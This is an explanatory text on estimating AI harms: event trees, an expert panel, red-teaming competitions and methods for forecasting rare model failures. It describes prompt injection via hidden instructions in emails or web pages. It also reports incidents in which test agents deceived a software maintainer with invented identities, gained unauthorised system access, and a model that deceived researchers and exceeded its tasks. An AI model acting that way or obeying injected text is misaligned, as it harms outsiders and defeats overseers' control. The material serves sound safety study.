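One way to estimate how often a harm will occur is to use an event tree, which starts with something going wrong and branches at each point where the outcome could differ. Suppose 10,000 eligible people apply to the benefits office each month, and the assistant drafts wrong refusals for 200 of them (2%). If caseworkers miss 30% of these errors, 60 refusals go out. If half of those people never appeal, 30 people a month lose money they were owed.

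Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. People who struggle with English may be more likely to get a wrong draft, because their forms are incomplete, and also less likely to appeal. An analyst who used the appeal rate for all claimants would then underestimate the harm.

Nuclear engineers combine event trees with fault trees, which start from the accident and trace back to its causes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have begun to do something similar for AI-assisted cyberattacks. They split an attack into steps, estimate how it would go without AI, and use models' test scores to help estimate how much AI changes each step.

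Some of the numbers can come from records or, as a later section explains, from statistical forecasts based on tests. For the rest, analysts ask experts. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates and reasons anonymously, see a summary of what the others wrote, and can then revise their answers. The anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the most senior expert.

### A panel of 272 experts

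The largest recent example for AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 272 experts for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 finished all three. It covered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and again assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions.

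"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. The panel's average probability was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if nothing changes. These are four of the highest:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
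| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The 21.5% in the top row is the estimated chance of any outcome that counts as a catastrophe, including a financial loss of $100 billion, so it should not be read as the chance of a million deaths. Most people would consider the financial loss far less terrible, and Saeri and colleagues accept that the different kinds of catastrophe may not be equivalent.

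The averages also hide disagreement. If nine experts in a hypothetical panel put the probability of a catastrophe at 2% and one puts it at 90%, the average is almost 11%. The study reports that its experts differed sharply on how much probability to give to catastrophic outcomes. The published ranges around the averages (16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities) show how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, not how far the experts might be from the truth.

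The panel had large gaps. Of the 211 experts who gave their region, 79% were from Europe or North America, three were from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two were from Africa. About 68% of the panel were men, and only nine members worked at companies that build the most advanced AI. Members needed at least two years' relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy, which excluded ordinary users and most people affected by AI systems. The panel rated those two groups as the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks.

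Members were also specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters did. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to join such a study. All of this suggests that the figures are too high, but not by how much. The ranking may be more reliable than the percentages, but even that is uncertain, because different people rated different risks and only 34 members claimed expertise in environmental harm.

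### Too little history

Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails by looking at thousands of valves, but no comparable record exists for AI systems that escape human control. Saeri and colleagues say this lack of past cases makes such estimates especially hard to calibrate. Ziosi and colleagues add that incident databases do not represent everything that could happen, and numerical scores can create a false sense of precision. On this view, reporting "21.5%" is worse than saying "we don't know", because an official may treat the number as a measurement.

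The usual reply is that an explicit estimate can be checked and corrected, whereas nobody can prove a word like "unlikely" wrong. Ziosi and colleagues note that an international standard on risk assessment already recommends comparing predicted outcomes with actual ones.

In practice, this reply works much better for some estimates than for others. The benefits office could test its assumption that caseworkers miss 30% of wrong refusals by slipping 100 wrong refusals into the drafts they review and stopping any they approve. If they approve 70, the office will learn within weeks that its forecast should rise from 30 people a month to 70. But if no catastrophe happens by 2030, that will hardly count against an estimate of 21.5%, which already implied that there would probably be none. Judging the panel would take many more forecasts than these 24, which are not independent of one another.

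It therefore seems best to estimate probabilities for the small, frequent steps that lead to a harm, and to treat a single number for a rare catastrophe as a summary of opinion. That opinion can still be useful, because officials have to decide how much to spend on precautions anyway, and an estimate with stated reasons is easier to challenge than an unstated hunch.

### What caseworkers and claimants can add

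The most important number in the benefits example is how often caseworkers miss a wrong refusal. If they miss 90% of them rather than 30%, three times as many people are harmed. The developer of the assistant is unlikely to know this rate. Caseworkers may know that everyone approves drafts in batches on Friday afternoons to meet a target, or that changing a draft requires a form that nobody has time to fill in. They may not say so if their manager is in the room, so the analyst should also check how long each approval takes.

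Caseworkers also know things that the data leave out. Saxena and colleagues point out that civil servants consider changes in a person's circumstances and efforts to find work, which may not be in the records. In Allegheny County, the screening tool predicted events up to two years ahead, while workers were trying to judge whether a child was safe now. A hotline worker could have explained this mismatch without knowing anything about machine learning.

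Claimants know other parts of the system, such as how long letters take and why people give up on appeals. The cleaner, for example, would have been the first to know that her letter was missing from the file. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, an American research centre on free speech, argues that the expertise needed to reduce harm often lies outside the companies that build AI models. It also warns that making each component less hazardous may not reduce the harm, because harms often come from how components interact. The cleaner's refusal is a good example of harm from such an interaction.

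But neither she nor the caseworker could easily have found all 80 unsafe actions. Finding them takes training, patience and access to the whole design, including when one database copies its records to another. It would be reasonable for an analyst to draw the diagram, and for caseworkers and claimants to correct it and identify the losses.

Choosing the losses can be the hardest part. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon note that engineers traditionally used STPA where people agreed on what was unsafe, such as a plane crash, but people often disagree about harms from AI. In San José, an official might have listed an undetected abandoned vehicle as a loss, while a resident might have listed the towing of a vehicle that a family lived in.

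## Red teaming

A hazard analyst can work out on paper how a benefits office might refuse someone it ought to pay, and a red team tries to make that happen. It might submit an invented claim, post a dismissal letter a few days before the assistant reads the file, and wait for the decision. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own troops and red pieces for the enemy. Computer security specialists later used the idea to test systems by attacking them, and AI developers adopted it from them.

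A red team that succeeds can show people an actual failure, but a failure to find anything is much harder to interpret.

### The steps of an exercise

Suppose the pharmacy chain hires a red team to attack its chatbot. The chain first has to decide which harms to look for, such as recommending an adult dose for a child or leaking another customer's prescriptions. Precise targets help, because testers and judges have to agree on whether an attack worked. In the Data & Society policy brief *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) write that the method suits flaws like revealing a credit card number but not contested ones like unfairness.

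A list of targets also limits what testers can find. In August 2023, more than 2,200 people attacked eight language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and judges accepted about half of their submissions. But the organisers chose all 21 challenges in advance, so nobody could discover a kind of failure that the organisers had not thought of.

The chain then chooses the testers and decides what access to give them. They might use only the website, as a customer would, or get the model without its safety filters. During the attack, they could pose as confused parents, reword a question the chatbot has refused, or lead up to it over a long conversation. If the chatbot reads emails or web pages, they could also hide instructions in those.

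Somebody must then judge the answers, and large exercises produce too many for people to read. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who make or use collections of attacks for testing language models. One had helped run a competition with more than two million interactions. Many used another language model as the judge, but some had found that it could score the same attack differently at different times.

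Finally, the company repairs the system and tests it again. It should try new attacks as well as the old ones, since a repair may block only the wording that the testers used. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises, mostly by AI companies, and 104 research papers. They often could not tell whether anyone had fixed the problems. In one of the rare clear cases, researchers showed that ChatGPT could reveal parts of its training data. OpenAI changed it only after the researchers published their findings, 90 days after they first told the company. Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for organisers, including how much risk is acceptable, who will make the repairs and how anyone will check that they worked. A company that decides how much risk is acceptable before the test will find it harder to explain away a bad result.

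### Testing the model or the service around it

Majumdar and colleagues distinguish red teaming a model from red teaming the whole system, which includes the people, procedures and decisions around the model. They divide a system's life into seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, and want red teams involved in all of them. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI.

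A team that posted a real letter to the benefits office would discover that the office can decide a claim before anyone scans the evidence. If the team attacked only the assistant, it would find nothing wrong with the cleaner's refusal. A team testing the pharmacy's whole service could ring the night desk at two in the morning to find out whether anyone answers.

Most red teaming of generative AI is much narrower than this. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They found that testers mainly typed requests into finished systems, or had programs do so. One security practitioner complained that "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models." This person saw the job as telling an organisation that it needed a risk assessment.

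Majumdar and colleagues argue that testing something already built misses the point of red teaming. That seems too strong. Challenging a project early is cheaper, but as Collingridge argued, that is also when people know least about its effects. And nobody can find out how a model responds to a particular request until the model exists.

### Experts, crowds and programs

Feffer and colleagues found three kinds of red team. The first was made up of experts in subjects such as medicine, law or national security. The second was a crowd of either paid online workers or visitors to an event. In the third, language models attacked other models or themselves.

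Experts usually had more time than crowd workers. Two of the six exercises lasted six or seven months before release, while crowd workers typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task. With so little time, some people kept repeating whatever attack worked easily and left more complicated risks untested. Giving a crowd more time and looser instructions might solve this, but none of the six exercises tried it.

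Programs can try far more attacks than people can. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares manual and automated attacks on the same set of challenges. Automated attacks succeeded more often on most challenges, especially those that required systematic search, though people sometimes did better on those that required creativity. If participants chose their own method, skill may explain part of the difference, since people who can write an attack program probably know more about models than those who can't.

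People and automated methods also find different attacks. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), people often miss very effective inputs that are too strange for anyone to write naturally, while automated methods tend to miss some human strategies, such as spreading an attack over several messages. A company that can afford both should use both. But a person still has to define what counts as a failure for an automated method. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, automated teams relied on filters trained on older collections of offensive text, so they could recognise only the kinds of offence in those collections.

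### What large competitions have found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes one of the largest public red-teaming competitions, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools and gave the agent a rule to follow in each. In one, a shopping assistant had to refuse to buy a gun for a 14-year-old. An AI judge ruled on each submission, and participants could appeal to human experts at government institutes.

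The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke every type of rule at least once. The table gives the share of sessions in which an attack worked. Participants attacked directly, by typing to the agent, or indirectly, by hiding instructions in material that the agent would read, such as a web page or an email.

| What the agent did | Direct | Indirect |
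|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopted a harmful goal | 7.0% | – |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| *All* | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The indirect attacks are the more worrying result for anyone trying to foresee harm. If the pharmacy's agent reads emails from suppliers, a stranger who never opens the chatbot could make the agent send out a patient's records. Parents and pharmacists at a workshop would probably not think of this, because neither the patient nor the pharmacist would have done anything unusual.

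The models in that competition are now old. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later competition that tested 13 models from newer families, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, against indirect attacks only. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The two competitions used different scenarios, so their results can't show whether models have become safer, but the newer models clearly had the same kind of weakness.

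Defences make attacks harder. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a ten-day contest in September 2025 with 217 active players and 11 challenges. About 98% solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34% solved the last, which had several layers of defence. More than 70 people still solved it, and any of them could have passed the method on to others.

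### Opening the test to everyone

Most people who enter red-teaming contests enjoy breaking software. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three pilots from late 2024 that tried to reach a wider public. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran all three with government partners.

The first exercise was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser get its facts wrong, and a film and television guide give away plots. The organisers drew on the 30 highest scorers for the second exercise, which tested office software in person at a security conference. In the third, held in Singapore and online, participants looked for bias in nine countries and languages.

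Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom work for Humane Intelligence, argue that governments almost anywhere could run similar exercises. The pilots show that members of the public will sign up. But the paper gives no success rates and does not compare the public's findings with those of a company's own team, so it is weak evidence that open entry finds more harms. Choosing the top scorers for the second pilot may also have reduced the variety that open entry was meant to provide.

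Public red teaming has an advantage over a design workshop because participants need to know less beforehand. They learn what a working system can do by using it and do not have to design anything, which avoids most of the difficulties that Bratteteig and Verne described. A parent who asks the pharmacy chatbot about a feverish three-year-old only has to recognise that the answer is dangerous, not know why the model gave it. Singh and colleagues point to research on social media feeds, credit scores and search results in which people who could not explain an algorithm still formed a sense of how it worked and how it affected them.

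Participants can need very different amounts of preparation. The young women who designed AI for meeting strangers safely first needed lessons on AI, whereas people at DEF CON attacked a model in 50-minute sessions.

Some failures are also easier for ordinary people to notice than for engineers. For example, anyone who speaks both English and Chinese could spot a problem that one interviewee described to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues. When asked whether long phone use harms eyesight, a model gave a harsh, sarcastic warning in English but told the user not to worry in Chinese.

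But participants get this advantage only because somebody has already built the system. Singh and colleagues criticise public events for letting people evaluate finished systems without a say in what developers build. This is close to what Delgado and colleagues call consultation.

### When testers find nothing

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the results of red teaming as a snapshot under specific conditions. Red teaming can prove that a system has a weakness, but cannot guarantee that there are none.

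The 2025 competition shows that a short test can pass many rules that would fail after a few more attempts. Afterwards, the organisers selected 4,700 of the attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not taken part. With one attempt at each type of rule, the attacks broke between 20% and 60% of the rules, depending on the model. With ten attempts, they broke nearly all of the rules on most models. Real use also goes far beyond what any team tries. This is how the medical study that Bengio and colleagues cite found unsafe answers from models that had done well on standard tests.

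A team's findings also depend on who is in it. All 22 of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from outside the field on red teaming language models. Nineteen tested only single exchanges, although the paper cites research in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns of conversation. The interviewees also tended to assess risk for people in general, without asking how it might differ for a child or an older adult. Fifteen were PhD students and only a few came from industry, so company teams may do better on all of this.

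Results depend just as much on what participants can access and when. The organisers of the 2026 competition switched off most models' step-by-step reasoning to make the comparison fairer, so participants attacked something different from what many customers use. In the 2025 competition, one model was added late, after participants had practised for weeks, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its failure rate. Neither decision was unreasonable, but someone who saw only the final ranking would not know about them.

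### How bad and how often

A successful attack may do little harm. Some of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed did not know how to count a response in which a model agreed to explain how to build a bomb but gave instructions that would never work. Others could not decide whether printing song lyrics was a copyright violation. One interviewee working abroad struggled to judge questions about smoking cannabis because the law differed from his home country's. Counting each of these as one success gives it the same weight as a leak of medical records.

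The numbers also don't measure how often a failure will happen in ordinary use. In the 2026 competition, 3.2% of attempts succeeded. Participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. Neither rate applies to customers, because the participants were trying to cause failures to win prizes. A failure that takes an expert a week to produce may never happen by accident, but some failures could happen daily because a clumsy question is enough to trigger them. Estimating how often failures happen in ordinary use requires a different kind of test, especially when they are rare.

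Some harms cannot appear in a transcript. The pharmacy chain might close its night desk because the chatbot is popular, even if every recorded conversation is accurate and polite. Friedler and colleagues conclude that red teaming cannot effectively assess harms that arise when people use AI in society, and Feffer and colleagues give environmental damage as an example of what it misses. Red teaming would also miss the flood of submissions that overwhelmed magazines and the curl project.

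### What a questionnaire would not have found

Even so, red teaming can find things that the methods in earlier sections can't. In each of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Officials filling in Canada's questionnaire could honestly report that a system has privacy protection, even though a stranger's email might get round it. Filling in the form more carefully wouldn't reveal this weakness, because it lies in how the model responds to particular words, which neither the officials nor the developer can work out just by thinking.

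A company also cannot easily dismiss a recorded failure of its own chatbot, as it might dismiss a scenario as far-fetched or a resident's fear as exaggerated. Engineers can repeat the same attack after every repair and on every new model. Red teaming is therefore a good way to turn a general worry into a specific fault that somebody can fix, but the list of faults is not a measure of safety.

### Tests that endanger outsiders

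Realistic tests can themselves cause harm. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks on what were meant to be simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the testers had switched off the developers' misuse filters and given the agents access to the open internet, to see the most the models could do.

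AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions targeting real people and organisations on the live internet, across ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

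Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to the agents' persistence in pursuing a difficult task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task was impossible within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. The actions began on 25 July, but AISI did not notice them until 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour.

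These events were few and happened under unusual conditions, and AISI could not at first tell to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test. In October 2026, AISI reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that when it replayed the scenario, telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

Anthropic has also described four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found three by having an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. That search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident, from January 2026, only when it reviewed them in August.

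The software maintainer was a stakeholder in AISI's test without knowing it existed, and AISI could not have asked for consent because nobody expected the agent to contact outsiders. AISI now plans to restrict internet access, monitor tests as they run and check that tasks are solvable. Restricting access will make the tests less realistic, since a real attacker could use the whole internet, but that seems acceptable if it avoids experimenting on people who haven't consented.

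### A model that OpenAI did not release

Feffer and colleagues studied six exercises, all of which found problematic behaviour and none of which led a company to withhold the model. They suggest one reason is that a company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicting interests, while outsiders who might recommend it usually have no power to block it.

Test results can stop a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had not followed instructions, had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers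 and had gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. Such behaviour would be most dangerous when a model works without human help, and OpenAI had expected this model to be much better at that than its predecessor.

These tests checked alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers and users intend. Neither article calls them red teaming or says how often the model misbehaved, so outsiders cannot judge how close the decision was. But OpenAI gave up a planned product because of what its own tests found, which is more than any company did in the six earlier cases. The testers worked for the company that could cancel the launch. A public red team that caught the model deceiving people could have published the transcript, but it would still have needed OpenAI to act.

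## Estimating rare failures from small tests

After a red team gets one wrong dose out of the pharmacy chatbot, the chain still does not know whether to expect one a year or a hundred a day. An ordinary test can measure the rate if the fault is common, but if it is rare, a test of practical size will probably find nothing, and researchers have to estimate the rate from indirect evidence.

### What a clean test shows

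Suppose the chain asks its chatbot 1,000 questions, picked at random from the kind that customers ask, and every answer is safe. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. The chain can reasonably rule out any rate that would make this result very unlikely, say less than 5%. Setting (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for r gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 1,000 safe answers, the 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.3%, which would still mean up to 3,000 dangerous answers in a million uses.

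*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the exact version of this formula. Bringing the bound below 10% requires 29 tests without a failure, 1% requires 299, and 0.1% requires 2,995. By the same formula, showing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses would require about three million such tests.

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, so a clean result isn't worthless. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a test would find nothing even though the fault is there:

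| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100. Both are large enough to catch a failure that happens once in 100 answers but would probably miss one that happens once in 10,000.

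These figures assume that the tests are independent, which they often are not. If the chain's 1,000 questions were 40 questions in 25 wordings each, even a weak correlation (0.1) between answers to the same question would make the 1,000 equivalent to only about 294 independent questions. The bound would rise from 0.3% to roughly 1%. Kaur adds that an expert who tries a hundred attacks, adjusting each one based on the last answer, has run only one trial.

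Outsiders often can't do this arithmetic for a company's tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% need not mean zero failures if the company gives neither the number of tests nor its rounding rule. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both failures and tests. Even exact counts can mislead. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had drawn a harmful response from Claude 2, but the model had answered each prompt five times. Readers can't use those figures to work out the rate of harmful responses per answer, which is what matters to users.

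### Safe answers that nearly went wrong

A language model picks its words partly at random, so asking it the same question many times can reveal failures that asking once would not. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models, without trying to bypass their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74% got at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

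Each input has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that it makes the model produce a specified unwanted output. An ordinary test records only whether one answer was safe, but an elicitation probability also shows how likely a failure was even when the answer was safe. This is enough for evaluators to forecast failures before they observe any.

### Extending the line

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the near misses in a small test to forecast the worst inputs in a large deployment. Anthropic's summary of the same title, written for general readers, compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

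The researchers first find the elicitation probability p of every test input, which is the probability that the input produces the unwanted output. If the unwanted output is one particular sentence, they can calculate p from the probability the model gives each word. Otherwise, they have to sample many answers and count how many contain the unwanted output.

They then convert each p into a score:

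s = −log(−log p)

A probability of 0.1% becomes a score of −1.93, 1% becomes −1.53, and 50% becomes 0.37. The score rises without limit as the probability approaches 100%, so extending a line of scores never produces a probability above 100%.

Next, they take the ten highest scores and work out what share S of inputs scores at least that high. Among 1,000 inputs, that is about one in 1,000 for the highest score and ten in 1,000 for the tenth. They plot the logarithm of S against the score and fit a straight line:

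log S = a·s + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer inputs reach higher scores. To forecast the worst of n inputs, they find the score that only one input in n exceeds, by setting S = 1/n:

s(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Each tenfold increase in n adds the same amount to the score s. Since −log p = e^(−s), each tenfold increase also multiplies −log p by the same fraction. A forecaster who knows that fraction can extrapolate p to larger n by hand.

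Suppose the worst of 100 dose questions gets a wrong answer with probability p = 0.1%, and the worst of 1,000 gets one with p = 1%. From 100 questions to 1,000, −log p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. If it keeps falling by a third for every tenfold increase in the number of questions, the forecast is as follows.

| Number of questions | −log p for the worst one | Chance of a wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
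| 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 13% |

If the chain had asked each of its 1,000 questions only once, even the worst question would probably not have produced a wrong dose. But among its customers' next 100,000 questions, it should expect one that gets a dangerous answer about one time in eight.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For a very wide range of distributions, the highest of many values follows one of three patterns. One is the Gumbel distribution, in which the share of values above x is 1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)), where μ sets the position of the curve and β its spread. When x is large, this is very close to e^(−(x−μ)/β), whose logarithm is −(x−μ)/β, a straight line with slope −1/β. A model's scores are not guaranteed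 to follow this pattern. Jones and colleagues suspected that they would, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, and then checked whether they did.

### Three kinds of forecast

The same line gives three measures of risk:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among all n inputs. In the example, it is 13% for 100,000 questions.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 10%, the example gives about one question in 51,000.
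- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one unwanted output when the model answers every input once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even when the risk from each input is low. If each of 100,000 questions has a one in 100,000 chance of a wrong dose, the chance of at least one wrong dose is 63%. The chain might care most about aggregate risk if a single death would be unacceptable. A company worried about criminals sharing a request that works would care more about worst-query risk.

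### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They calculated how likely two Claude models and their base models were to answer each question with one particular sentence of harmful information. They then used as few as 100 questions to forecast the highest probability among up to 90,000.

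Forecasts of the worst-query risk among 90,000 questions, made from a test of 900, came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts did, and errors were smaller with larger tests. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A company should therefore not base a release decision on one such forecast.

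The comparison method, a log-normal model, fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so hundreds of harmless inputs influenced its forecast for the worst ones. Its average error was 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight line. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a risky model look safe.

One fixed sentence poorly represents the many ways a model can give dangerous advice. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term. The estimates were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average (0.17 powers of ten), though the probabilities were larger in this experiment, which left less room for very large errors. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would, for example, resist being switched off.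 Its average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve.

These forecasts extrapolated by at most a factor of a thousand, because checking them required running the larger test too. A company that used 1,000 tests to forecast failures across a billion uses would be extrapolating by a factor of a million, which is far beyond the range researchers have checked.

### When the forecast is too low

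The straight-line forecasts were too high about two-thirds of the time. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains that this happens because the method plots the worst of 1,000 inputs as if about one input in 1,000 were that bad. On the logarithmic scale it uses, the worst input is on average rarer than that, so the predicted risk climbs too fast. An earlier version, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, called overestimation the safety-favourable direction. The later version warns that the excess is not a reliable safety margin, because its size depends on the number of tests and on the model.

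Other errors can outweigh it. The true curve may bend upwards beyond the range of the test, or the test may lack a rare kind of input that is much more dangerous than the rest. Schwarzer and Niekum show the second problem with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Specially engineered attacks made up 0.32% of the inputs. A test of 44 inputs usually contained none of them, but a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so a forecast from the test missed the main danger.

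Schwarzer and Niekum found something similar with toxic messages that people had sent to chatbots. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, it was about 60 times too low, although the deployment was only eight times the size of the test. In the study by Jones and colleagues, one model had written all the questions on a topic from the same instructions, so the questions were probably more predictable than messages from real people.

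Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model so that its worst failures lie closer to the line. In the password game, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic messages, a version that changed the model as little as possible cut it by a factor of 3.2. A model trained this way could learn to score well without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. The researchers sampled longer replies to check for this and found no leaks, but they recommend that anyone using the method also test the model on measures not used in its training.

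### Making rare failures common

The tail forecast needs good elicitation probabilities, and getting them by counting failures takes a lot of computation. In 2024, the research group ARC compared methods that take less computation on the simplified problem of estimating how often a small language model would produce a given word when fed random text. The best methods used *importance sampling*, in which researchers deliberately make the failure more common and then correct the estimate to account for that.

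Angell and colleagues apply the idea to whole answers. They alter the model's internal activity so that it behaves badly much more often, and collect its answers. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, divided by how likely the altered model was. Suppose an altered pharmacy chatbot gives 200 wrong doses in 1,000 answers, and the original was 2,000 times less likely to give each of those 200 answers. The original's failure rate is then about 200/1,000 × 1/2,000, or one in 10,000. The researchers could estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 answers, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct counting requires.

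Angell and colleagues also found that a harmless-looking change of wording can greatly increase the chance of a harmful answer. When somebody asked Llama-3.1-8B for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in eight million. For the worst of 25 rewordings, it was 28%. A company that tests only one version of each question could therefore badly misjudge the risk. But from estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, the researchers could predict quite reliably how bad the worst of the others would be.

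Other researchers have tried different ways of making failures easier to find:

- Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compare a model before and after safety training, then reverse and exaggerate the change until failures are common. From about 1,000 labelled answers, they can estimate rates as low as one in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.
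- Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train an altered copy of the model to fail. They estimated the chances of events as rare as one in a billion, and for events rarer than one in ten million their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct counting in the settings that were easiest to check.
- Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model alone and spend more of the testing budget on half-finished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.
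- Kim, Gu and colleagues, in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, search for the few inputs that cause most of the failures. On templates for school mathematics problems, this needed up to 156 times fewer runs, and it revealed different failure rates in models with the same test score.

Small failure rates matter when a company wants to know whether a repair worked. Reichherzer and colleagues trained a model to write safer code for checking passwords and similar secrets. Two thousand answers from before the training and two thousand from after it typically contained no failures, so nobody could tell whether the training had helped. Counting failures directly took a few hundred thousand answers to show that it had helped.

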